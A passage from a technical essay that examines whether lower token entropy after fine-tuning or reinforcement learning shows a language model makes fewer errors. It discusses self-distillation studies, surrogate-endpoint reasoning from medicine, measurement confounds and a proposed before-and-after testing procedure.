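Whether dispersion fell or rose between these two models therefore depends on how it is measured. Entropy over the full vocabulary would probably be lower after SSD, while entropy after truncation at a high temperature was higher. Zhang and colleagues do not report total entropy before and after SSD, so the fall in the real model is an inference from the thinner tail and the theory.

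### Training on text that was mostly not code

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SSD helped simply because many of the model's samples were good programs that it learned to imitate. They sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the samples contained no extractable code, and some began as sensible Python but turned into gibberish in several languages. Training on all the samples still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%.

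The 48.1% is the best result from 100 combinations of training checkpoint and decoding temperature, so selection probably inflated it somewhat. However, 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, so the improvement does not depend on one lucky combination. Performance fell below the original model's at a decoding temperature of 1.3 and dropped further at 1.5.

This result makes it unlikely that SSD works mainly by showing the model correct programs, but some of the effect could still come from them. About 37% of the samples, or nearly 4,000, contained code after some reasoning, and nobody checked how many of those programs worked.

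The stress test also fits the theory imperfectly. If the training samples were drawn without truncation, a model that fitted them perfectly would behave like the original at a different temperature. Training on samples drawn at temperature 2.0 and decoding at 0.9 would be equivalent to decoding the original at 1.8 with the same decoding truncation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that decoding alone could match SSD in this special case. Their sweep of the original model does not show whether it would, because the recommended top-p was 0.8 and the stress test used 0.95. If the original model did not reach about 48% under the matching settings, the gain would have to come from something outside this idealised account, such as how fine-tuning generalises across prefixes.

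### What nobody counted

The evidence for the accuracy gain is direct, because the researchers ran the programs. The evidence for the mechanism consists of a toy task, a theoretical analysis and curves that combine tokens from many positions without separating the positions by type. The curves do not show whether the token chosen at any position was right, and neither the main paper nor its appendices report error counts at individual locks or forks.

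The paper therefore can't show how many of the newly solved problems the model solved by avoiding a distractor and how many by choosing a better algorithm. Errors could even increase at some locks while the tail gets thinner, as in the example where the right token's target probability fell from 0.90 to 0.77. SSD made this model better at programming whatever the mechanism. It may have done so by making locks safer, which is a reasonable hypothesis but still needs a direct test.

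Other work shows that parts of such a test are feasible. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) classified positions in 60 reasoning traces per model family as fork-like, lock-like or neutral, using measures such as the number of tokens with at least a third of the top token's probability. This identifies candidate forks and locks, but not errors. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) removed individual tokens and measured the change in accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, the effect of removing a token was almost uncorrelated with entropy (correlations stayed between −0.07 and 0.07), so entropy alone would be a poor way to choose which positions to check.

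Changes at forks also do not guarantee better answers. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied student models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities on text the students write. It counted a fork as resolved when the student came to prefer the same token as the teacher. Llama and Gemma students resolved more forks without a corresponding gain in accuracy, and their mean entropy roughly doubled, from 0.169 to 0.345 nats for Llama and from 0.150 to 0.315 nats for Gemma. Two small Qwen students became more accurate, while their entropy stayed about the same or fell slightly.

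### Replications and rival explanations

The closest thing to an independent replication had the opposite result. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to programming questions, and it then did worse than the starting model on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Training on answers that had passed the model's own checks improved its scores.

This was an inexact repeat of SSD. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p at 0.95, while Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 and 0.8 for a later model of the same size. But a low sampling temperature can't fully explain the failure, because Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with tighter truncation, and its pass@1 rose by 3.5 points. The conflicting results show that training on raw samples does not reliably help, but too many settings differ to say which one matters.

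Other evidence is less direct. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a software-engineering agent explain its own attempts in writing, then trained it on the explanations alone without filtering them for quality. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. This supports the idea that a model can improve from its own unchecked text, but the agent saw test feedback before it wrote the explanations, which SSD does not use. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) adopted sampling at a high temperature (1.5) to train models to state their confidence. The benefit over cooler sampling was modest and within the margin of error.

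In distillation from a teacher model, a high temperature may harm performance on code. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) found that pass@1 on programming was clearly higher with a teacher temperature near zero. It attributes this to high-temperature targets, which can give noticeable probability to tokens that look plausible but break the program. That study kept the teacher's 256 most likely tokens, whereas most of the SSD runs kept 20 or fewer. This difference is consistent with the view that high-temperature sampling needs tight truncation.

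A more ordinary explanation for SSD's gains is that fine-tuning changed the form of the answers. It appears to have done so on AIME mathematics problems, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answered with a block of code instead of a number after SSD, and its score on the 2024 problems fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. On programming problems, always ending with a complete program would help. Longer reasoning before the program might also help, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how solution length changed. The largest gains came on hard problems, which longer reasoning could explain but a change of format alone probably could not.

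Both 30-billion-parameter Qwen models kept most of their other abilities, staying within about two points of their original scores on tests of mathematics, general programming and general knowledge. But the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripts.

### Skywork-R1V3

Reinforcement learning can also change dispersion unevenly. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 38-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its developers trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems. Between training steps 140 and 220, the reward rose and mean token entropy fell, but tokens with entropy above 6.8 became more frequent.

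Such rare spikes barely affect the mean. If steps with an entropy of 7 went from 2 to 10 in every 10,000, the mean would rise by less than 0.006. If the figures are in nats, an entropy of 6.8 is equivalent to an even choice among about 900 tokens, which is far more dispersed than a choice between two or three methods.

The developers suggest that these tokens may reflect exploration or harder problems. They also report that entropy at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" correlated strongly with accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, and they used this entropy to choose between saved versions of the model. However, entropy also rose sharply as training became unstable in a later experiment with a high learning rate on harder problems.

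The report does not compare accuracy between answers with and without the very high-entropy tokens. Those tokens could mark useful exploration in some answers and the start of gibberish in others, and we can't distinguish between the two using the fall in mean entropy.

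## What a before-and-after comparison must show

Suppose a team trains a model, finds that its answers are less dispersed than before, and concludes that it now makes fewer errors. The argument has two premises:

1. Highly dispersed answers are wrong more often than other answers.
2. After training, fewer answers are highly dispersed.

Both can be true while the number of errors stays the same or rises. The conclusion needs a third premise, that the error rate at each level of dispersion stayed the same.

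### The missing premise

If we sort answers by level of dispersion, the overall error rate is

error rate = Σ (share of answers at the level) × (error rate at the level)

The first premise concerns the error rates at each level before training, and the second concerns the shares. Neither covers the error rates at each level after training, and the invented example below shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

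| | Before training | After, if the error rate at each level holds | After, if the answers that moved keep their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with high dispersion | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate at high dispersion | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share with low dispersion | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Error rate at low dispersion | 5% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Overall error rate | 12% | 6.75% | 12% |

The last two columns have the same dispersion figures, but the error rate nearly halves in one and doesn't change in the other. If the error rate at low dispersion rose to 15%, the overall rate would be 16.25%, and the model would make more errors than before even though it appeared more certain.

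In this example, 15 of every 100 answers move from high to low dispersion. If they are typical of the high-dispersion group, 6 of them were wrong before training. The low-dispersion error rate can stay at 5% only if fewer than one of the 15 is wrong after training. Accepting the third premise therefore means assuming that training corrected nearly all of these errors, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove.

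Even in the better outcome, errors that come without a high-dispersion warning rise by 19%, although total errors fall by 44%. Before training, there are 12 errors per 100 answers, of which 8 have high dispersion and 4 do not. After training, there are 6.75 errors per 100 answers, of which 2 have high dispersion and 4.75 do not.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved a related result for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Even someone with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs can't work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data without an assumption that determines how the correct labels depend on those inputs.

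Their own method relies on such an assumption. It sets a threshold on entropy or confidence so that the share of old examples on the uncertain side equals the known error rate. It then uses the share of new examples on that side as its estimate of the new error rate. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But those tests changed the data and kept the classifier fixed, whereas training changes the model. In the example above, the method would give the same estimate for both outcomes.

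According to *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), another common assumption is that the model is calibrated on the new data. This is risky to assume after RLVR, which can make a model more overconfident.

Reinforcement learning may also raise a model's confidence for reasons that have little to do with errors. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, points to the features a model computes from each prefix before it produces logits. Features from different prefixes often have similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another (1 means the same direction). When training rewards a token after one prefix, part of the update therefore also raises that token's logit after other prefixes. Most sampled tokens are ones the model already favoured, so this part of the update tends to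 sharpen its existing preferences.

### How far fewer errors can lower entropy

Fewer errors do lower entropy somewhat, because wrong answers usually have more of it. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the average by outcome:

mean entropy = (share right × mean entropy of right answers) + (share wrong × mean entropy of wrong answers)

Fewer errors can lower mean entropy by only a limited amount. On MATH500, Ding and colleagues found a mean entropy of 0.177 nats for right responses and 0.371 for wrong ones. If half the responses are right, the overall mean is 0.274. Raising accuracy to 75% without changing either group's mean would lower it to 0.226, and perfect accuracy would lower it to 0.177. Any further fall has to come from lower entropy within the groups.

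In Jin and colleagues' experiments, standard GRPO with four updates per batch cut the same model's entropy by 95%, from 0.366 to 0.018 nats. Fewer errors could explain the whole drop only if wrong answers had at least 20 times the entropy of right ones before training. In Ding and colleagues' data, wrong answers had about twice the entropy of right ones.

Yu and colleagues tested six RLVR methods on two Qwen2.5 models and found that the first premise mostly held after training. They compared right and wrong answers to the same questions in 12 model versions. Wrong answers had higher token entropy in all 12, and the 95% confidence interval excluded equality in 10.

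Even so, the methods' order by total entropy did not match their order by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with it got 71.0% of MATH500 problems right, compared with 36.0% before training and 68.6% to 77.2% for the other five methods. Both exceptions among the 12 versions were GTPO models, so the warning signal was least certain for the method that lowered entropy the most.

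### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. A trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers may measure blood pressure or tumour response instead.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Among patients with the same surrogate history, the rate of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the true outcome, and the treatment's effects on the surrogate must not cancel out in the average risk.

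One of Prentice's examples is the use of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. In simplified form, the death rate splits just as the error rate did:

death rate = (share without advanced cancer × death rate without it) + (share with advanced cancer × death rate with it)

The criterion allows screening to change how often advanced cancer occurs, but not the risk of death among women who have it or among women who do not. For a language model, training corresponds to screening, high dispersion to advanced cancer, and error to death.

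A surrogate can be valid for one treatment and invalid for another. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not for comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, even if entropy tracked errors during supervised fine-tuning, it may not do so during RLVR.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a surrogate can fail. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The trial randomised only patients whose extra beats had already diminished on one of the study drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's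 *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The extra beats predicted death and the drugs reduced them, yet patients on the drugs died about two and a half times as often. The drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the trial's result to kinds of heart disease it did not study, and the comparison with language models needs similar care. The trial shows that this form of argument can fail badly, but not how often training breaks the link between dispersion and error.

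Prentice's criterion is also very demanding. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* describes it as scientifically sound but impractical for most trials. For language models, an approximate version may be enough. In the example above, the error rate at low dispersion could rise from 5% to just under 10.5% and errors would still fall overall.

### Other reasons the figures can change

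A measured fall in dispersion may come partly from changes in what is being measured, most commonly the text. If each model is scored on its own outputs, the prefixes differ, and the new model may simply write more predictable text. The remedy is to run both models over the same texts and record their next-token distributions at every step. The following invented figures are mean entropies in nats.

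| | Text by the old model | Text by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with the old model | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Scored with the new model | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Dispersion falls from 0.30 to 0.15 when each model is scored on its own text. When both models are scored on the same text, it falls by only 0.05 or 0.07, so more than half of the apparent change comes from the difference in text.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used shared prefixes to compare a base model with two versions trained by RLVR. The base and trained distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The base model had been confident at some of the positions that changed.

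*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simpler comparison, in which both models score a single greedy continuation. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability was 0.95. Part of this correlation is probably due to arithmetic, because a token with a probability of 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.01, so training can raise it by at most 0.01, whereas a token at 0.5 can rise by 0.69.

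Response length affects mean token entropy even when no individual step changes. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that token entropy was highest at the start and end of a response. Suppose the first 20 and last 20 tokens average 0.8 nats and the rest average 0.1. The mean is then 0.38 for a 100-token answer and 0.17 for a 400-token answer, so training that only lengthens answers from 100 to 400 tokens would appear to more than halve their dispersion.

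Whether entropy rises or falls with length depends on the setting. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that it rose as base models continued articles, stories and programs, while Yang and colleagues found that it usually fell. One possible reason is truncation. Cao and colleagues sampled without it and suspect that rare tokens push a text off course, whereas Yang and colleagues used top-p, which removed most rare tokens.

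Temperature and truncation must also be the same for both models, when measuring errors as well as dispersion. If a new release comes with new recommended settings, a second test can run each model with its own recommended settings, since users will get those.

Tokenisers can differ between model families and sometimes between releases. If one tokeniser treats "Edinburgh" as a single token and another splits it in two, the same 0.3 nats of uncertainty about the word averages 0.3 per token with the first and 0.15 with the second. Dividing the total uncertainty by the number of characters or words instead of tokens removes most of this effect.

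A change in the mix of prompts can also lower the average. If easy prompts average 0.1 nats and hard ones 0.4, raising the share of easy prompts from 50% to 80% lowers the mean from 0.25 to 0.16 with no change in the model. Training can also affect some prompts more than others. Jin and colleagues found that entropy on the prompts themselves fell during RLVR for both mathematics and other subjects, but fell more for mathematics, the subject of the training. A test with only mathematics problems would therefore overstate the general fall.

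A threshold chosen for the old model may flag fewer of the new model's answers even if the number of errors stays the same. The team should keep the old threshold to test the third premise, but set a new one to judge whether dispersion is still a useful warning.

### A sound test

A comparison that deals with these problems would have seven steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of questions that the training did not use.
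2. Score both models on the same texts, including reference solutions and outputs from each model.
3. Have each model answer every question several times under the same decoding settings.
4. Grade the answers by a method that plays no part in the dispersion score.
5. Report the error rate at each level of dispersion, along with overall error, calibration, AUROC and pass@k.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the old model at a lower temperature.
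7. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the questions.

The second step shows how the next-token distributions changed. The third step is still needed because a model makes its errors while continuing its own text, where one poor choice can affect everything after it. Measuring how varied the final answers are also helps. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) samples 32 responses per question and calculates both token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. It gives all unfinished responses the same label, so a model that often reaches the length limit could look consistent.

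A before-and-after comparison should also record answer length and the share of unfinished answers. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, answers began to reach the length limit, the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%, and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 0.2%.

Independent grading matters because a grader and the dispersion score can share a bias, such as one related to answer length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of grading answers across four models and four datasets. Some graders based on word overlap favoured short answers, and some uncertainty scores were higher for long ones. With those graders, answer length alone looked like a competitive predictor of error. When a language model graded the answers, length ranked last. Language-model graders also agreed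 with human annotators more than the other graders did on 450 samples.

Santilli and colleagues show that random grading mistakes unrelated to the dispersion score mostly move AUROC towards 0.5. Mistakes that depend on answer length can raise or lower it. If training changes answer length, these mistakes can create or hide a difference between the old model and the new one.

The measures in step 5 capture different things. Suppose, as in the first example, that 88% of answers are right before training. A model that assigns 88% confidence to every answer has an expected calibration error of 0, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 60% to high-dispersion answers and 95% to the rest also has an error of 0. The two models differ in their Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0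 if wrong). The first model's score is 0.106 and the second's is 0.086, where lower is better.

Outsiders can seldom check calibration from published reports. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Pass@k can reveal a loss of useful variety. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter GTPO model nearly doubled its greedy accuracy on MATH500, but its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6%. They also estimated how many distinct correct strategies each model still used. Methods that preserved more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but they compared only five or six methods for each model size.

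The sixth step tests whether training did more than lowering the temperature could do. The team lowers the old model's temperature until its dispersion matches the new model's, then compares their errors. If both models make about the same number of errors, training may have achieved little beyond sharpening. If the new model makes clearly fewer, its lower dispersion alone can't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran part of this control for self-distillation, and no temperature they tried brought the original model within 11 points of the trained one.

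Cao and colleagues made a similar comparison without grading answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to as little as 0.8 and instruction tuning each reduced entropy but raised log loss, the average surprisal of the tokens in human-written text. The models became more certain while giving the human continuation a lower probability on average. This doesn't prove that they made more errors, because an answer can differ from the human text and still be right.

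Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, because several answers to one question are not independent. In a paired bootstrap, the analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of questions with replacement, recalculates the difference between the models each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

With one answer to each of 1,000 questions, a fall in errors from 12% to 6.75% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, before any gain in precision from pairing answers to the same question. With 200 questions, the margin would be 5.7 points, so the data would be compatible with no improvement. Error rates within a single dispersion level are even less certain. If only 50 answers have high dispersion after training, an error rate of 40% among them has a margin of about 14 points. These margins also leave out variation between training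 runs, which can be measured only by training the model more than once.

A further experiment could show which changed steps affect the answer. The Qwen Pilot Team had the base model write solutions but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' distributions differed sharply. For one trained version, replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. Putting base-model tokens into about 5% of positions in the trained model's solutions removed the gain. Many of the replacement tokens looked like reasonable alternatives to a human reader, who could not have recognized their importance from their wording or from a change in mean entropy.

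### When a fall is good evidence

A fall in dispersion is good evidence of fewer errors if error rates at each level of dispersion held steady or fell in earlier graded tests of the same training method on similar tasks. A team that has checked several training runs this way can reasonably use dispersion as an early sign of progress in the next one.

The direct check that takes the least work is to grade a random sample of the new model's low-dispersion answers. In the first example, their error rate is 5% if the third premise holds and 10.5% if the answers that moved to low dispersion kept their errors. A sample of 400 would give margins of about 2 and 3 percentage points, respectively, which is enough to distinguish the two rates.

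The evidence is much weaker when training directly rewards low entropy or agreement between samples. Such training acts on the marker itself, as the heart drugs did, so the marker can improve with no change in the outcome.

### The probability of the right token

When the right token is known, its probability is a better measure than dispersion. At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the chance of an error at that step is 1 minus the right token's probability. Entropy can't show whether the chance of an error rose or fell, as these two invented steps, each with two possible tokens, illustrate.

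| | Right token before | Right token after | Entropy before | Entropy after | Chance of error before | Chance of error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 10% | 1% |
| Step B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 90% | 99% |

The right token at a lock is often known. It may be a variable name that a program has to repeat, a digit in a worked calculation or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If several tokens are acceptable, the analyst can add up their probabilities. The analyst has to give both models the same correct prefix, which can come from a solution that has passed its tests.

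The average probability and the average surprisal of the right token are both worth reporting, because surprisal gives much more weight to severe failures. Surprisal falls by 0.10 nats with the change at step A and rises by 2.30 nats with the one at step B.

This measure is also limited because there may be no single right token at a fork, and because the measure assumes a correct prefix. A model may assign the right final answer a probability of 0.99 when given a correct solution but rarely write such a solution itself, so the team still has to grade complete answers.
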